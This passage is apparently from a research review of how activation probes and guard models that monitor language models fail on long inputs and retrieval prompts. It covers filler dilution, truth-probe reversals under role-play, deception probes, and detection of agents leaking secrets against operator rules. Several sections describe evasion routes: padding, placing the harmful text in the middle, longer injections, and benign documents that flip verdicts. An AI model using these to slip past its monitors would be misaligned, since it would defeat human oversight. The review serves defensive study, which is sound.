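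Filler affected harmless inputs much less. It lowered the share that the guard models correctly passed by 1.3 points on average. The mean and attention probes for Gemini had the same pattern.

*LongGuard* also has measurements at the intermediate lengths missing from the Gemini study. The table shows recall with filler for four of the guard models.

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
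|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |

WildGuard and PolyGuard perform similarly on 256-word inputs, but at 4,096 words WildGuard misses 86% of harmful inputs and PolyGuard misses 13%. Probes may differ just as much at these lengths, so testing them on 4,000-word inputs could be informative even for a system that accepts a million tokens.

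Some of these losses cannot occur with a probe, because a probe always produces a number. At the longest length, four of the guard models failed to give a readable verdict on 6.5% to 39.7% of inputs, with WildGuard the highest, and Chen and colleagues counted each failure as an error.

### How the harmful passage loses influence

Chen and colleagues examined six of the guard models to find out how dilution causes misses. A guard model produces its verdict from the activation at the last token of its input, so they measured that token's attention to the harmful passage. When the added text was filler, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew 128-fold. Evenly spread attention would have fallen by a factor of up to 128, so the attention heads do weight the harmful passage more heavily than the filler, but not enough to offset the added text.

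As attention to the passage fell, the model's score for an "unsafe" verdict fell relative to its score for "safe", until many verdicts changed. With repetition, attention to the harmful text rose and the scores showed no consistent shift towards "safe". The three measurements (attention, verdict scores and recall) remained correlated after the researchers controlled for length. They note that this is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

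They also hid parts of inputs of 8,192 words and more. Hiding everything except the harmful passage raised the guard models' recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they hid the passage and left only an equal amount of filler visible, the models still flagged 24.0% of inputs, so some of the original 47.8% may not have been real detections of the passage. In a separate test, they multiplied the attention to the passage by eight in the 5% of heads that favoured it most consistently. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in these heads therefore contributes to the failure, but increasing it raised recall much less than hiding the filler, which added 22 points.

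This explanation also does not account for the 18-point loss with repetition. Chen and colleagues suggest that this loss reflects context-window limits and positions beyond those used in training.

A last-token probe is the type of probe most like a guard model, because both depend on the information that attention gathers at one position. The probe may be at a further disadvantage, since it usually monitors a general-purpose model not specially trained to find harmful text. Chen and colleagues compared each guard model with the general-purpose model its developers started from. At 32,768 words, the attention heads most focused on the harmful passage gave it 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention in the guard model as in the general-purpose model. Largely the same heads favoured the passage in both models, so the guard training seems to have strengthened an existing ability.

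Probes that score every token are less like guard models. When filler comes after a request, the request's token scores do not change, so any drop in performance must come from the aggregation rule. When filler comes first, the activations may change too. Separate error rates for the two orders in the Gemini study would show how much of the drop is due to aggregation alone.

### Harmful share and position

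In *LongGuard*, guard models caught 73.7% of harmful prompts when the harmful passage made up at least half of the text, and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. For harmful model responses, the rates were 83.5% and 33.6%. A 200-token request in a 900,000-token prompt is about 0.02% of the text.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked language models to list the harmful sentences in prompts that also contained harmless ones. Across both kinds of sentence, the models performed best when about a quarter of the prompt was harmful. As that share rose further, they found more of the harmful sentences but also mislabelled more of the harmless ones. The proportion of sentences they labelled harmful was often close to the true proportion, even when they picked the wrong sentences.

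Listing every harmful sentence in a prompt is harder than deciding whether to flag the whole prompt. A model that lists only three of ten harmful sentences has 30% recall in the study, but those three would be enough to flag the prompt. The study is good evidence that dilution makes harmful sentences harder to find, but its recall figures do not predict how many harmful prompts a probe would miss.

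The two studies partly disagree about how position affects detection. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's test with 1,500-token prompts, the Llama model found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last. In *LongGuard*, guard models did better when the harmful passage was at either end than in the middle. For harmful prompts, this advantage grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. At 32,768 words, recall for passages at the very end of harmful prompts dropped sharply, and the average advantage across prompts and responses shrank from 24 points to 17.

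A request's position in the input has no direct effect on a mean or maximum score, since both treat every token alike. Position can matter indirectly, because the text before a request changes the request's activations. It should matter most for a probe that reads only the last token. An attacker can choose the position, so a detector's average performance over several positions may overstate how well it would do against a deliberate attack.

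The subject of the filler made a smaller difference. In *LongGuard*, recall was about 2 to 4 points higher when the Wikipedia text was related to the harmful passage's topic than when it was random. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the model sensitive to the subject. Recall also fell sharply with other kinds of filler. With source code, the closest match to the Gemini prompts, it fell from 83.7% to 49.0% across the six guard models.

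### Splitting the input and sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues tested two fixes that require no retraining. The first splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each and flags the input if any piece is unsafe. Splitting raises the share of harmful text in the piece that contains it. The second divides the attention logits by a temperature below 1 in the heads that favour harmful text, which makes their attention more selective. The researchers chose the settings for both fixes separately for each input length.

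Splitting the input improved F1 more than sharpening attention did. At 32,768 words, it raised the average F1 of the six guard models from 40 to 79. But it also almost tripled the amount of text to process at that length, and it raised the false positive rate across all lengths from 16.9% to 29.4%. Sharpening attention required less processing and raised the false positive rate only to 21.9%.

The higher FPR comes from taking the maximum score across pieces, because each piece is another chance for a false alarm. With 64-word pieces, the FPR rose from 22% for inputs of four pieces to 75% for inputs of 512. As in the Gemini study, the FPR rose much more slowly than it would if false alarms on different pieces were independent. If they were, the 22% rate at four pieces would imply 63% at 16 pieces and 98% at 64, but the measured rates were 31% and 44%. The researchers had removed any Wikipedia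 text that guard models flagged, so the FPR could rise faster on ordinary documents.

Neither repair can be applied directly to probes. Running the monitored model again on each piece would use up most of the compute that a probe saves. Grouping the existing token scores into windows would take less compute, but the activations behind those scores would still reflect all the earlier text. Sharpening the monitored model's attention could change its answers to users.

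A designer can, however, sharpen an attention probe's weights by lowering the temperature. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.36 would widen the gap from 3 to the 8.4 that the request needs to keep half the weight at 900,000 tokens. It would also widen the lead of any harmless token with a high logit. As the temperature approaches zero, all the weight goes to the token with the highest logit, and Veličković and colleagues warn that in a trained model this may be the wrong token.

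## Do activations keep their meaning over a long context, and do deception probes still work there?

A better aggregation rule fixes dilution only if the token scores are still right. Earlier text changes the activations of later tokens, which can shift a probe's scores up or down. Sometimes it also reverses their ranking, so that false statements score as true and true ones as false. When that happens, changing the threshold or the aggregation rule won't help.

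In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found reversals of this kind in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They tested factuality probes, which estimate whether an answer is true. These differ from deception probes, but other researchers have proposed them as lie detectors because a model may be lying when it asserts something its own activations mark as false.

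### A truth probe that reverses during a conversation

The researchers wrote sets of yes/no questions in which the correct answer was "yes" about half the time. They put each question to Gemma twice as a user message, supplied "Yes" as the model's reply once and "No" the other time, and recorded the activation at that word. This gave them activations for a true and a false reply to every question, regardless of which Gemma would have chosen. They then used logistic regression to find the direction that best separated true replies from false ones.

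They fitted the probe on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They then tested it on other generic questions and on questions about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences). They asked both kinds in an empty context and again after each turn of a conversation.

To summarise the results, they computed a margin:

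margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, a⁻ is the wrong answer, and the sum runs over all the questions. Suppose the probe gives the correct answer to one question a score of 3 and the wrong answer −2. That question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation raises both scores by 4, the question still adds 5, and a higher threshold would put things right. If the conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3, because the wrong answer now looks more factual than the correct one. Every score comes from a single token, so a fall in the margin cannot come from averaging over irrelevant text.

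In a warm-up experiment, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The margin shrank after the instruction and was negative by the end of the third exchange. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. These probes had probably learned which answer the model is inclined to give. In ordinary prompts that is nearly always the true answer, so the training data had too few examples where the two differed.

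To remove this shortcut, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, so the new probe had to separate true from false answers whether or not the prompt had inverted the model's behaviour. They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One, from earlier published research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god.

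In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's subject. Inverting the probe's output would not fix this, because the probe would then be wrong about the generic questions. Gemma's own answers changed similarly. The table shows how often it answered correctly.

| Questions | Empty context | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
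|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Training the probe on opposite-day prompts did little to prevent other kinds of reversal. A probe trained without them reversed to a similar extent in both conversations. Using a different layer would not have helped much either, because the reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, where factuality becomes readable, and stayed fairly consistent in the later layers.

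Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method, did worse still. It looks for a direction that gives consistent signals on yes/no questions, without using labels. Of 100 runs, 70 classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly in a short test prompt. After a conversation, many of these 70 did worse than chance even on generic facts, while the labelled probe stayed reliable on subjects the conversation had not touched.

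### Role-play and length

The reversals happened over the course of a conversation, but several results are evidence against length as the cause. The opposite-day prompt was enough to cause a reversal with only three short exchanges. The margin mostly held for the generic questions, even though they came after exactly the same text as the questions about consciousness or chakras.

Lampinen and colleagues also replayed an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. Length cannot explain these reversals, because the input only got longer. In a separate test, they added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. This moved the margin for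 chakra questions a long way back towards the correct answers but did not make it positive. It also unexpectedly lowered the margin on generic questions.

Fiction changed the margin much less than the conversations did. The researchers put two science-fiction stories in the context, each written in reply to a user's request. The first, about a civilisation inside the sun, was written for a request for ten pages and barely changed the margin. The second, about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious, changed it somewhat more.

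The researchers think the activations adapt to the role the model is playing. They consider this more likely than a change in the model's beliefs, partly because the changes reverse so quickly. The margin reversed in much the same way even when they repeated the user's half of the consciousness conversation and Gemma wrote its own replies.

The evidence for role-play is good but limited. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and chose ones likely to produce large changes. They note that asking the question may alter the role, and they have not identified the mechanism. The stories differ from the conversations in subject as well as form, so the comparison does not fully separate playing a role from reading about a topic. The researchers also measured length in turns. They did not put neutral text of increasing length before the same questions, which would show whether length has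 a smaller effect of its own.

If role-play is the main cause, different long inputs carry different risks. A codebase pasted around a request gives the model no new character to play, so the failures on Gemini's million-token prompts probably come more from dilution. A companion chatbot that has spent weeks agreeing with a user's delusions is more like the chakras conversation. Lampinen and colleagues leave large codebases to future work, so the prediction about codebases is untested.

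The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, so a developer who checked a probe on a small model could miss the problem. The researchers reproduced the opposite-day reversal on Qwen3 14B, a model from another family, but could not run the longer tests on it because it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty context. That left no reliable baseline for measuring change.

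Lubana and colleagues made a broader argument in *Priors in Time* (2025). As Lampinen and colleagues summarise it, the main methods for interpreting language models neglect how representations change over a sequence. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, break activations down into thousands of features, which researchers usually label as if each meant the same thing at every position. The criticism applies equally to a probe, which is a single direction with a fixed label. However, this is an argument about interpretation methods in general, not a test of deception probes.

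The Gemma experiments did not test deception probes either, and truth probes and deception probes have different aims. A model playing a god may say false things without intending to mislead. A truth probe should flag these statements, but a deception probe that doesn't flag them may be working correctly, although an operator worried about deluded users would still want to know about them. Researchers have to test deception probes directly to find out how context affects them.

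### The instructions that define deception

Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions in a probe's training data accounts for about 71% of the variation in performance. This does not mean that 71% of a probe's errors in use come from the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model.

In the same analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of layer explained 2.7% of the variation, the set of training facts 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were similar, with 71.0% for the instructions and 0.3% for the tokens. The small effect of token choice is compatible with the large effect of aggregation on long prompts, because all the token options were averages over some part of the model's reply, such as the first five tokens or everything except the last five. The analysis did not test taking a maximum or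 require probes to find a short passage in a long input.

The researchers then looked for better instructions. Across ten deception datasets, the original wording gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement gave 0.721. The mean rose to 0.797 when they chose the best of 16 instruction pairs for each dataset. Each pair targeted one type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because they chose each pair after seeing its results on that dataset. On lies told under pressure, where the original probe did worse than chance, the best pair reached only 0.697.

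Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Gemma's activations therefore contained information that separated honest from deceptive replies in nearly every dataset, but the original probe used the wrong direction. Some of that information may be specific to each dataset, since a probe trained and tested on the same source can use any regular difference between the two classes.

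One example from Natarajan and colleagues resembles the role-play effect in the truth probes. The system prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing, with instructions to protect the company's reputation even if that means leaving things out. A customer then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the facts classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may score honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, a role assigned in the context can also change what this probe's score means.

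Some of the ten datasets come from *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of honest and deceptive replies across six scenarios. The original probe reached an AUROC of 0.984 on one of these datasets, a game in which the model has to convince a user of something. Natarajan and colleagues attribute this high score to the explicit instruction to lie, which they say produces a stereotyped pattern that even a generic probe can find. They do not report the benchmark's transcript lengths or break down its results by length, and all their tests are conversations or question-answering tasks. The score is therefore not evidence that the probe works on long contexts or agents.

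### Writing style and the choice of layer

Long inputs mix many kinds of writing, and a probe trained on plain factual answers may not work on all of them. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested this on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for honesty and once with an instruction to give false answers. The probe used the activation at the last token of each reply. On new questions in the same plain style, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model.

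Kumar then asked the models to reply in eight other styles, including pirate talk, slang, academic prose and sarcasm, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies in each. The mean AUROC fell to 0.652 on the smallest model, 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the largest. Kumar argues that the probe did poorly on larger models because they follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the surface cues that the probe had learned.

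Training on varied styles seemed to solve the problem. Kumar added replies in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. On the largest model, the mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.983. Kumar concludes that the earlier collapse came from narrow training data, not from a limit on what activations can show.

Most of that improvement, however, came from Kumar's switch from layer 27 to layer 34 for the largest model during the second experiment. The table shows the effect of each change separately for the four unseen styles.

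| Style | Layer 27, plain training | Layer 34, plain training | Layer 34, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The mean rose by 0.436 when the layer changed and by another 0.062 when the training data changed. If the layer is the only other difference between the two experiments, it accounts for about seven-eighths of the recovery. Varied training still helped, especially with sarcasm, but a developer who added pirate talk to the training data and kept the probe at layer 27 might get a very different result. Validation on plain replies did not reveal the problem, since the probe at layer 27 scored almost perfectly on them.

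The layer may not fully explain the difference between the two experiments. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe with plain training averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on these four styles in the first experiment and 0.92 in the second, and its AUROC on robotic replies rose from 0.542 to 0.993. Kumar explains the discrepancy only for the largest model, so the size of the original drop in AUROC is uncertain for both models.

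The probe detected that the model was working under a deceptive instruction, whether or not the reply was false. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have given the correct answer despite its instructions. The probe scored these examples as highly as the successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 or more for both groups on the two models that Kumar checked. Detecting the instruction could be useful for catching bad intentions. But in a long deployment, a model might begin to deceive a user without any such instruction, and this experiment gives no evidence that the probe would detect this.

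The same kind of probe could also rank replies in the wrong order on another type of deception. On the largest model, Kumar applied the probe trained on instructed false answers to examples from MASK, a benchmark in which models contradict what they appear to believe. The AUROC was 0.147, meaning a deceptive reply scored below an honest one in about 85% of pairs. The equivalent probe on the 12-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.753.

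Kumar varied style and model size but not length, and the paper's main results don't include transcript lengths. The results show that changing the surrounding instructions can make a probe fail even when its input is a single token at the end of the reply. It is unclear from them whether 50,000 tokens of mixed writing before a plain reply would also make a probe fail.

### An agent under pressure to leak a secret

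Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested probes on agents, which build up context as they work. In each episode, an agent reads a file containing a secret, such as a password-like token for deploying software, which the operator has told it never to share. A second agent then openly asks for the secret, repeatedly, for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times before giving in. In the development data, Qwen3-32B leaked the secret in 66 of 152 episodes.

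Before the agent wrote each output, the probe used the activation at the last input token to predict whether that output would contain the secret. It is not a deception probe or a hidden-instruction probe, because a teammate makes the request openly and the agent breaks the rule without hiding it. Raghav also trained the probe on the same kind of episodes it was tested on, so the study does not test whether a probe trained on short prompts works on long ones.

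On new Qwen episodes, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. At a threshold that flagged about 5% of outputs in harmless development episodes, it caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of outputs in episodes where the agent never gave in. A language model given the same conversation, but no special training, caught 10 of the 38 at a similar false-alarm rate. Most of the probe's advantage came from its training, since a word-counting classifier trained on the same examples and given only the latest message had an AUROC of 0.96.

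Leaks could be predicted well only just before they happened. In the development episodes, the AUROC was 0.96 for whether the agent was about to leak the secret, 0.75 for whether it would do so on its next output, and 0.53 for whether it would ever do so. Activations early in an episode are therefore almost no help in predicting how it will end. When Raghav reran some episodes from the same starting point, they often ended differently, which suggests that the outcome was often still undecided at that point.

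The score also means something narrower than "the agent is about to break its rule". When Raghav fed saved conversations back into the model with the rule changed to permit sharing, the median change in the score for the leaking outputs was zero. In new episodes, the probe flagged 98% of forbidden disclosures and 97% of permitted ones when they came straight after the agent had read the file. When the agent had done something else in between, the rates fell to 61% and 33% respectively. Some of that gap may reflect pressure rather than permission, because the agent never had to be talked into sharing when it was permitted.

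The study does not break down its results by token count, and its main measure could not reveal an effect of length. Leaks tend to happen in early rounds, so a detector could score well just by treating early rounds as risky. To prevent this, Raghav compared each leak only with other outputs from the same scenario and round. This makes the AUROC fairer, but it also removes most of the variation in length.

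The closest evidence on context length is how detection varied with the number of steps between reading the secret and leaking it. Among forbidden leaks, the probe flagged 45 of 46 that came immediately after the agent read the file, 5 of 7 that came two steps later, and 14 of 24 that came three or more steps later. The signal may fade as text accumulates after the secret, or the later leaks may be different, with more refusals and persuasion before them. There are too few cases to tell which.

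On Qwen, the word-counting classifier's AUROC was 0.93 when it used only the latest message and 0.71 when it used the whole input. Raghav suggests that the long, repetitive input may dilute the useful words, much as irrelevant tokens dilute a probe's mean score. The drop did not occur on gpt-oss-20b, the other model in the study, where the whole input worked slightly better than the latest message.

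False alarms also add up over an episode, as they do over the tokens of a long prompt. The 51 episodes in which Qwen never gave in had a median of 23 scored outputs, and 30 of them (59%) had at least one false alarm. If each output had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the figure would have been 69%. Shutting down the agent at the first flag would therefore stop it in most of the episodes where it kept the secret.

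With a stricter threshold, the probe wrongly stopped 2 of 51 episodes, but it caught only 10 of the 38 leaking episodes by the time of the first leak. Raghav chose that threshold using the test episodes, so the result is the best available compromise, and an operator should expect worse. With a threshold chosen on the training episodes, and the same target of wrongly stopping about one episode in twenty, the probe wrongly stopped 29% on the test set.

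## What happens when the added text is retrieved documents?

A few harmless documents can change a detector's classification even when the prompt stays fairly short. A search system picks retrieved documents because they resemble the user's question, unlike the random filler and pasted code used in most of the length experiments. The best measurements of their effect come from guard models. Nearly all the evidence on probes concerns instructions hidden in the documents, not deception or misuse.

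### From a question to a retrieval prompt

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, built a typical retrieval pipeline:

1. They cut English Wikipedia into about 28 million passages of at least 1,000 characters each.
2. For each question, a search program called BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, picked the top five.
3. A template combined the passages and the question. It opens with an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and the documents, then lists the passages, and ends with the question.
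4. The model read the combined prompt and answered.

The training data for a probe trained on bare questions includes neither the template, which adds an instruction that the user did not write, nor pages of third-party prose on the same subject as the request. In a company's system, the documents might be emails, manuals or chat logs, and some will contain instructions to the reader, such as "send the signed form to the address below". One prompt then contains text written by the developer, the user and several other people.

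The order of the parts also matters. This template puts the question after the passages, so the passages can change the question's activations. Putting the question first would prevent this, but a last-token probe would then read the activations at the end of a passage written by a third party.

### Whose behaviour should the detector judge?

In a short misuse prompt, the harmful text and the user's intent are the same thing. Retrieval separates them, as these hypothetical cases show.

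| Case | Harmful intent? | Harmful document? | Harmful response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A historian asks about a famous poisoning, the search returns a page with a recipe, and the model gives only the history | No | Yes | No |
| A user asks how to poison a neighbour, the search returns an encyclopedia entry on garden plants, and the model refuses | Yes | No | No |
| A user wants an email summarised, the email contains an order to forward the inbox, and the model ignores it | No | Yes | No |
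| The same email, but the model obeys | No | Yes | Yes |

A probe gives one score for the whole prompt, and its training labels have to determine which column that score refers to. Labels from short prompts don't, so a misuse probe trained on them might flag the historian even if its designer only wanted to catch people with bad intentions.

Existing detectors differ in which text they judge. According to She and colleagues, a verdict should depend on the question or the response, and never on harmless documents. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model from the software company ServiceNow that checks conversations for unsafe content in the assistant's replies and attacks in the user's messages. Given a standalone text, the model checks all of it for both. An operator could submit a retrieval prompt either way, and that choice changes what the model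 judges.

Retrieved documents also make deception harder to detect, because a model that accurately repeats a false claim from a retrieved page is not lying. Kumar suggests monitoring intent with probes trained on deceptive instructions and checking the output with other methods.

### How often guard models change their verdicts

She and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which they prompted to act as guards. They collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks and had each model judge every question twice, once alone and once inside a retrieval prompt with five passages. A *flip* is a case where the two verdicts differ, and the *flip rate* is the share of cases that are flips.

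The flip rate measures consistency, not accuracy, so it can be computed without labels. Where labels exist, the researchers also count negative flips, in which the verdict goes from right to wrong.

They ran the same test of the guard models on responses. Eight language models answered the harmful questions with retrieved documents in the prompt, and each guard model classified the same response with and without those documents in its input.

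| What the guard model judged | Cases | Average flip rate | Share of flips from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 6,795 | 10.9% | 72% |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous | 1,569 | about 14% | 33% |
| Responses to the harmful questions | 54,179 | 8.4% | 64% of 150 checked by hand |

On harmful questions, flip rates ranged from 3% to 24% across the five models, with Llama Guard 4 the highest. About 90% of Llama Guard 4's flips turned a detection into a miss, so its miss rate rose by roughly 19 percentage points. The average rise was 7.3 points across all five models and a little over 4 points without Llama Guard 4.

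The documents tended to push verdicts on questions towards "safe". Changes from "unsafe" to "safe" made up 72% of the flips on harmful questions, where they cause misses, and 67% of those on harmless questions, where they correct false alarms. She et al. call this a benign-context bias. They suggest that guard models may associate informational prose with safety, or may default to "safe" when a complicated input makes them uncertain.

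Close to a third of the flips were from below the threshold to above it, so the documents did not simply lower every score. A lower threshold might have corrected a uniform drop. The researchers compared verdicts rather than scores, so it is unclear how many of the flipped verdicts a new threshold would correct.

Verdicts on responses did not lean this way. Of 200 flips the researchers checked by hand, including 50 on responses to harmless questions, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe". Consistency on questions did not carry over to responses. gpt-oss-20b was the second most consistent model on questions but the least consistent on responses, with a flip rate of about 15%.

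Neither of the two remedies tested helped much. Setting gpt-oss-120b to reason at length cut its flip rate by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on responses. The smaller gpt-oss model often ran out of tokens while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. A prompt telling the guard model to ignore retrieved passages reduced flips on questions for three of the five models and on responses for all five. But for four of the five, it raised the share of question flips that changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one.

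An operator who only cares about the user's intent can avoid most of this problem by checking the question before retrieval. A probe would need a separate pass over the question alone, which takes little compute because questions are short. This check would not detect a harmful document or a harmful response.

### One document or ten

She et al. also varied the number of passages from one to ten. One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. On responses, gpt-oss-20b's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, and the other models' rates rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points over the range tested. On questions, the number of passages made little difference to three of the five models. They conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause.

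This looks different from the dilution result in *LongGuard*, where recall kept falling as inputs grew to 32,768 words. Part of the difference is the range of lengths. Most eight-passage prompts exceeded Llama Guard 2's window of about 8,000 tokens, which suggests that ten passages took up 10,000 to 16,000 tokens, less than half of *LongGuard*'s maximum. A change of format can also take effect immediately, much as a brief "opposite day" instruction reversed the truth probes in Gemma.

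However, the results do not rule out dilution. A 20-token question makes up 100% of the text on its own, about 2% with one 1,000-token passage, and 0.2% with ten. A detector whose score depends on that share would lose most of its signal when the first passage is added and little more with each later one.

The flip rate also understates the later passages' effect on recall, because it counts flips in both directions, and opposite flips cancel out. With one passage, 55.1% of Llama Guard 4's flips on harmful questions were negative, so new misses only slightly outnumbered new detections. With ten passages, 94.7% were negative. Even if the flip rate had stayed the same, the net increase in misses would have been almost nine times as large. For Llama Guard 3, the negative share rose from 50.4% to 75.1%. One document therefore made these two models inconsistent, but most of the lost recall came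 with the later ones.

The published comparison goes from a bare question directly to a retrieval template with one passage. Including a template with no documents would help separate the effect of the format from that of the text.

To test whether relevance matters, the researchers replaced the search results with five random Wikipedia passages. On responses, random passages caused 1.4 to 2.6 points fewer flips in four of the five models, possibly because relevant text is harder to ignore. On questions, they caused fewer flips in three models and more in the other two, including Llama Guard 4. Switching to a search program that matches passages by meaning instead of shared words reduced most of the flip rates, but the overall pattern was similar.

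### TaskTracker, a probe built for retrieval

TaskTracker, the best-known probe designed for retrieved text, was developed at Microsoft by Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (*Get my drift?*, 2024). It checks documents for hidden instructions. The researchers count any such instruction as an attack, even a harmless one, because a document should only supply information.

TaskTracker deals with the variety of user requests by comparing the model with itself. The model first processes the user's request alone, and the software records the activation at the last token. The model then processes the request together with the retrieved text, and the software records the last-token activation again. The probe scores the difference:

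Δ = a(request + document) − a(request).

Both passes include a short added prompt to list the requests the model is about to carry out. This is meant to make the instructions more prominent in the activation, and the model never has to write the list. A logistic regression then separates the activation differences caused by clean documents from those caused by documents with an injected instruction.

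The training documents were single paragraphs from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers inserted ordinary tasks, such as trivia questions, at the beginning, middle or end of each paragraph, and used no jailbreaks or malicious requests. The test set included jailbreaks, malicious requests, coding tasks and multi-paragraph documents from another question set, HotPotQA. On each of six open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probe on the best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.99.

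The probe could also distinguish an instruction from an ordinary question in the text. For one test, the researchers added questions to clean paragraphs as natural prose, such as "you may be wondering what the capital of France is". The poisoned versions instructed the model to answer the same questions. On the smallest model, the probe's AUROC was 0.997 at a late layer and 0.577 at an early one, so this distinction depends heavily on the choice of layer.

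The evidence on document length is thin. The researchers included the longer HotPotQA documents to check that the probe was not relying on length, since an injection makes a document longer. They also used a private set of about 13,000 examples, some with documents of over 10,000 tokens. On this set the AUROC fell to 0.934, and retraining on similar data raised it back to 0.989. But the set also contained other languages, unusual encodings, code and very subtle injections, and the main results give a single figure for all of it, so the long documents might have caused much of the drop or none.

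On some models, long jailbreak prompts hidden in a document changed the activations less than short instructions did. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a short command stands out more against the surrounding prose. If so, an attacker could evade the probe by writing a longer injection, whereas dilution would predict that longer injections are easier to detect. But the jailbreaks were also less clearly phrased as instructions, so length may not be the reason.

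TaskTracker's signal was about as strong when the model ignored the injected task as when it carried it out, so a high score does not mean that the model obeyed. In terms of the table above, the probe classifies the document rather than the response.

The detector can also react to harmless documents that happen to contain instructions. The researchers asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise logs of real chatbot conversations and measured how far the text moved its activations, using a second version of the detector that outputs a distance. Clean documents averaged 0.55 and poisoned ones 1.57. The harmless chat logs averaged 1.15, but this fell to 0.54 when a strongly worded prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the log. A probe's false alarms in a retrieval system may therefore depend on how the developer words the prompt template.

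### Documents from an unfamiliar source

Later work suggests that TaskTracker is sensitive to the kind of document. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TaskTracker with the paper's own detector on 2,000 examples for each combination of document type and instruction set. The training and validation data used Wikipedia articles and instructions from a collection called LaMini. BIPIA is a separate benchmark of injected instructions.

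| Test data | TaskTracker accuracy | Wen and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, LaMini instructions | 95.95% | 99.60% |
| Wikipedia, BIPIA instructions | 94.60% | 99.45% |
| News, LaMini instructions | 89.80% | 98.35% |
| News, BIPIA instructions | 89.45% | 96.90% |

TaskTracker's performance fell by a little over one percentage point on new instructions. It fell by about six points when the documents changed from encyclopedia articles to news, although the task and the injected instructions stayed the same. A developer who tests a probe on many kinds of attack but only one kind of document would miss the larger drop.

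Wen and colleagues' detector instead examines each document alone, before it enters the prompt, so neither a template nor the user's question can affect the result. It combines the last-token activation with gradients, which measure how the model's parameters would have to change to make the reply "Sure" more likely. The activations alone did nearly as well, with 96.20% accuracy on the hardest combination. Leaving out the gradients therefore keeps most of the benefit and avoids an extra backward pass through the model.

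Checking each document separately makes at least one false alarm more likely. On the hardest combination, the detector was wrong 3.1% of the time. If that were also its error rate on harmless documents, and the errors were independent, about 15% of harmless questions with five documents would lose at least one document. The researchers also removed very long articles from both document sets, so the results provide little evidence about long documents.

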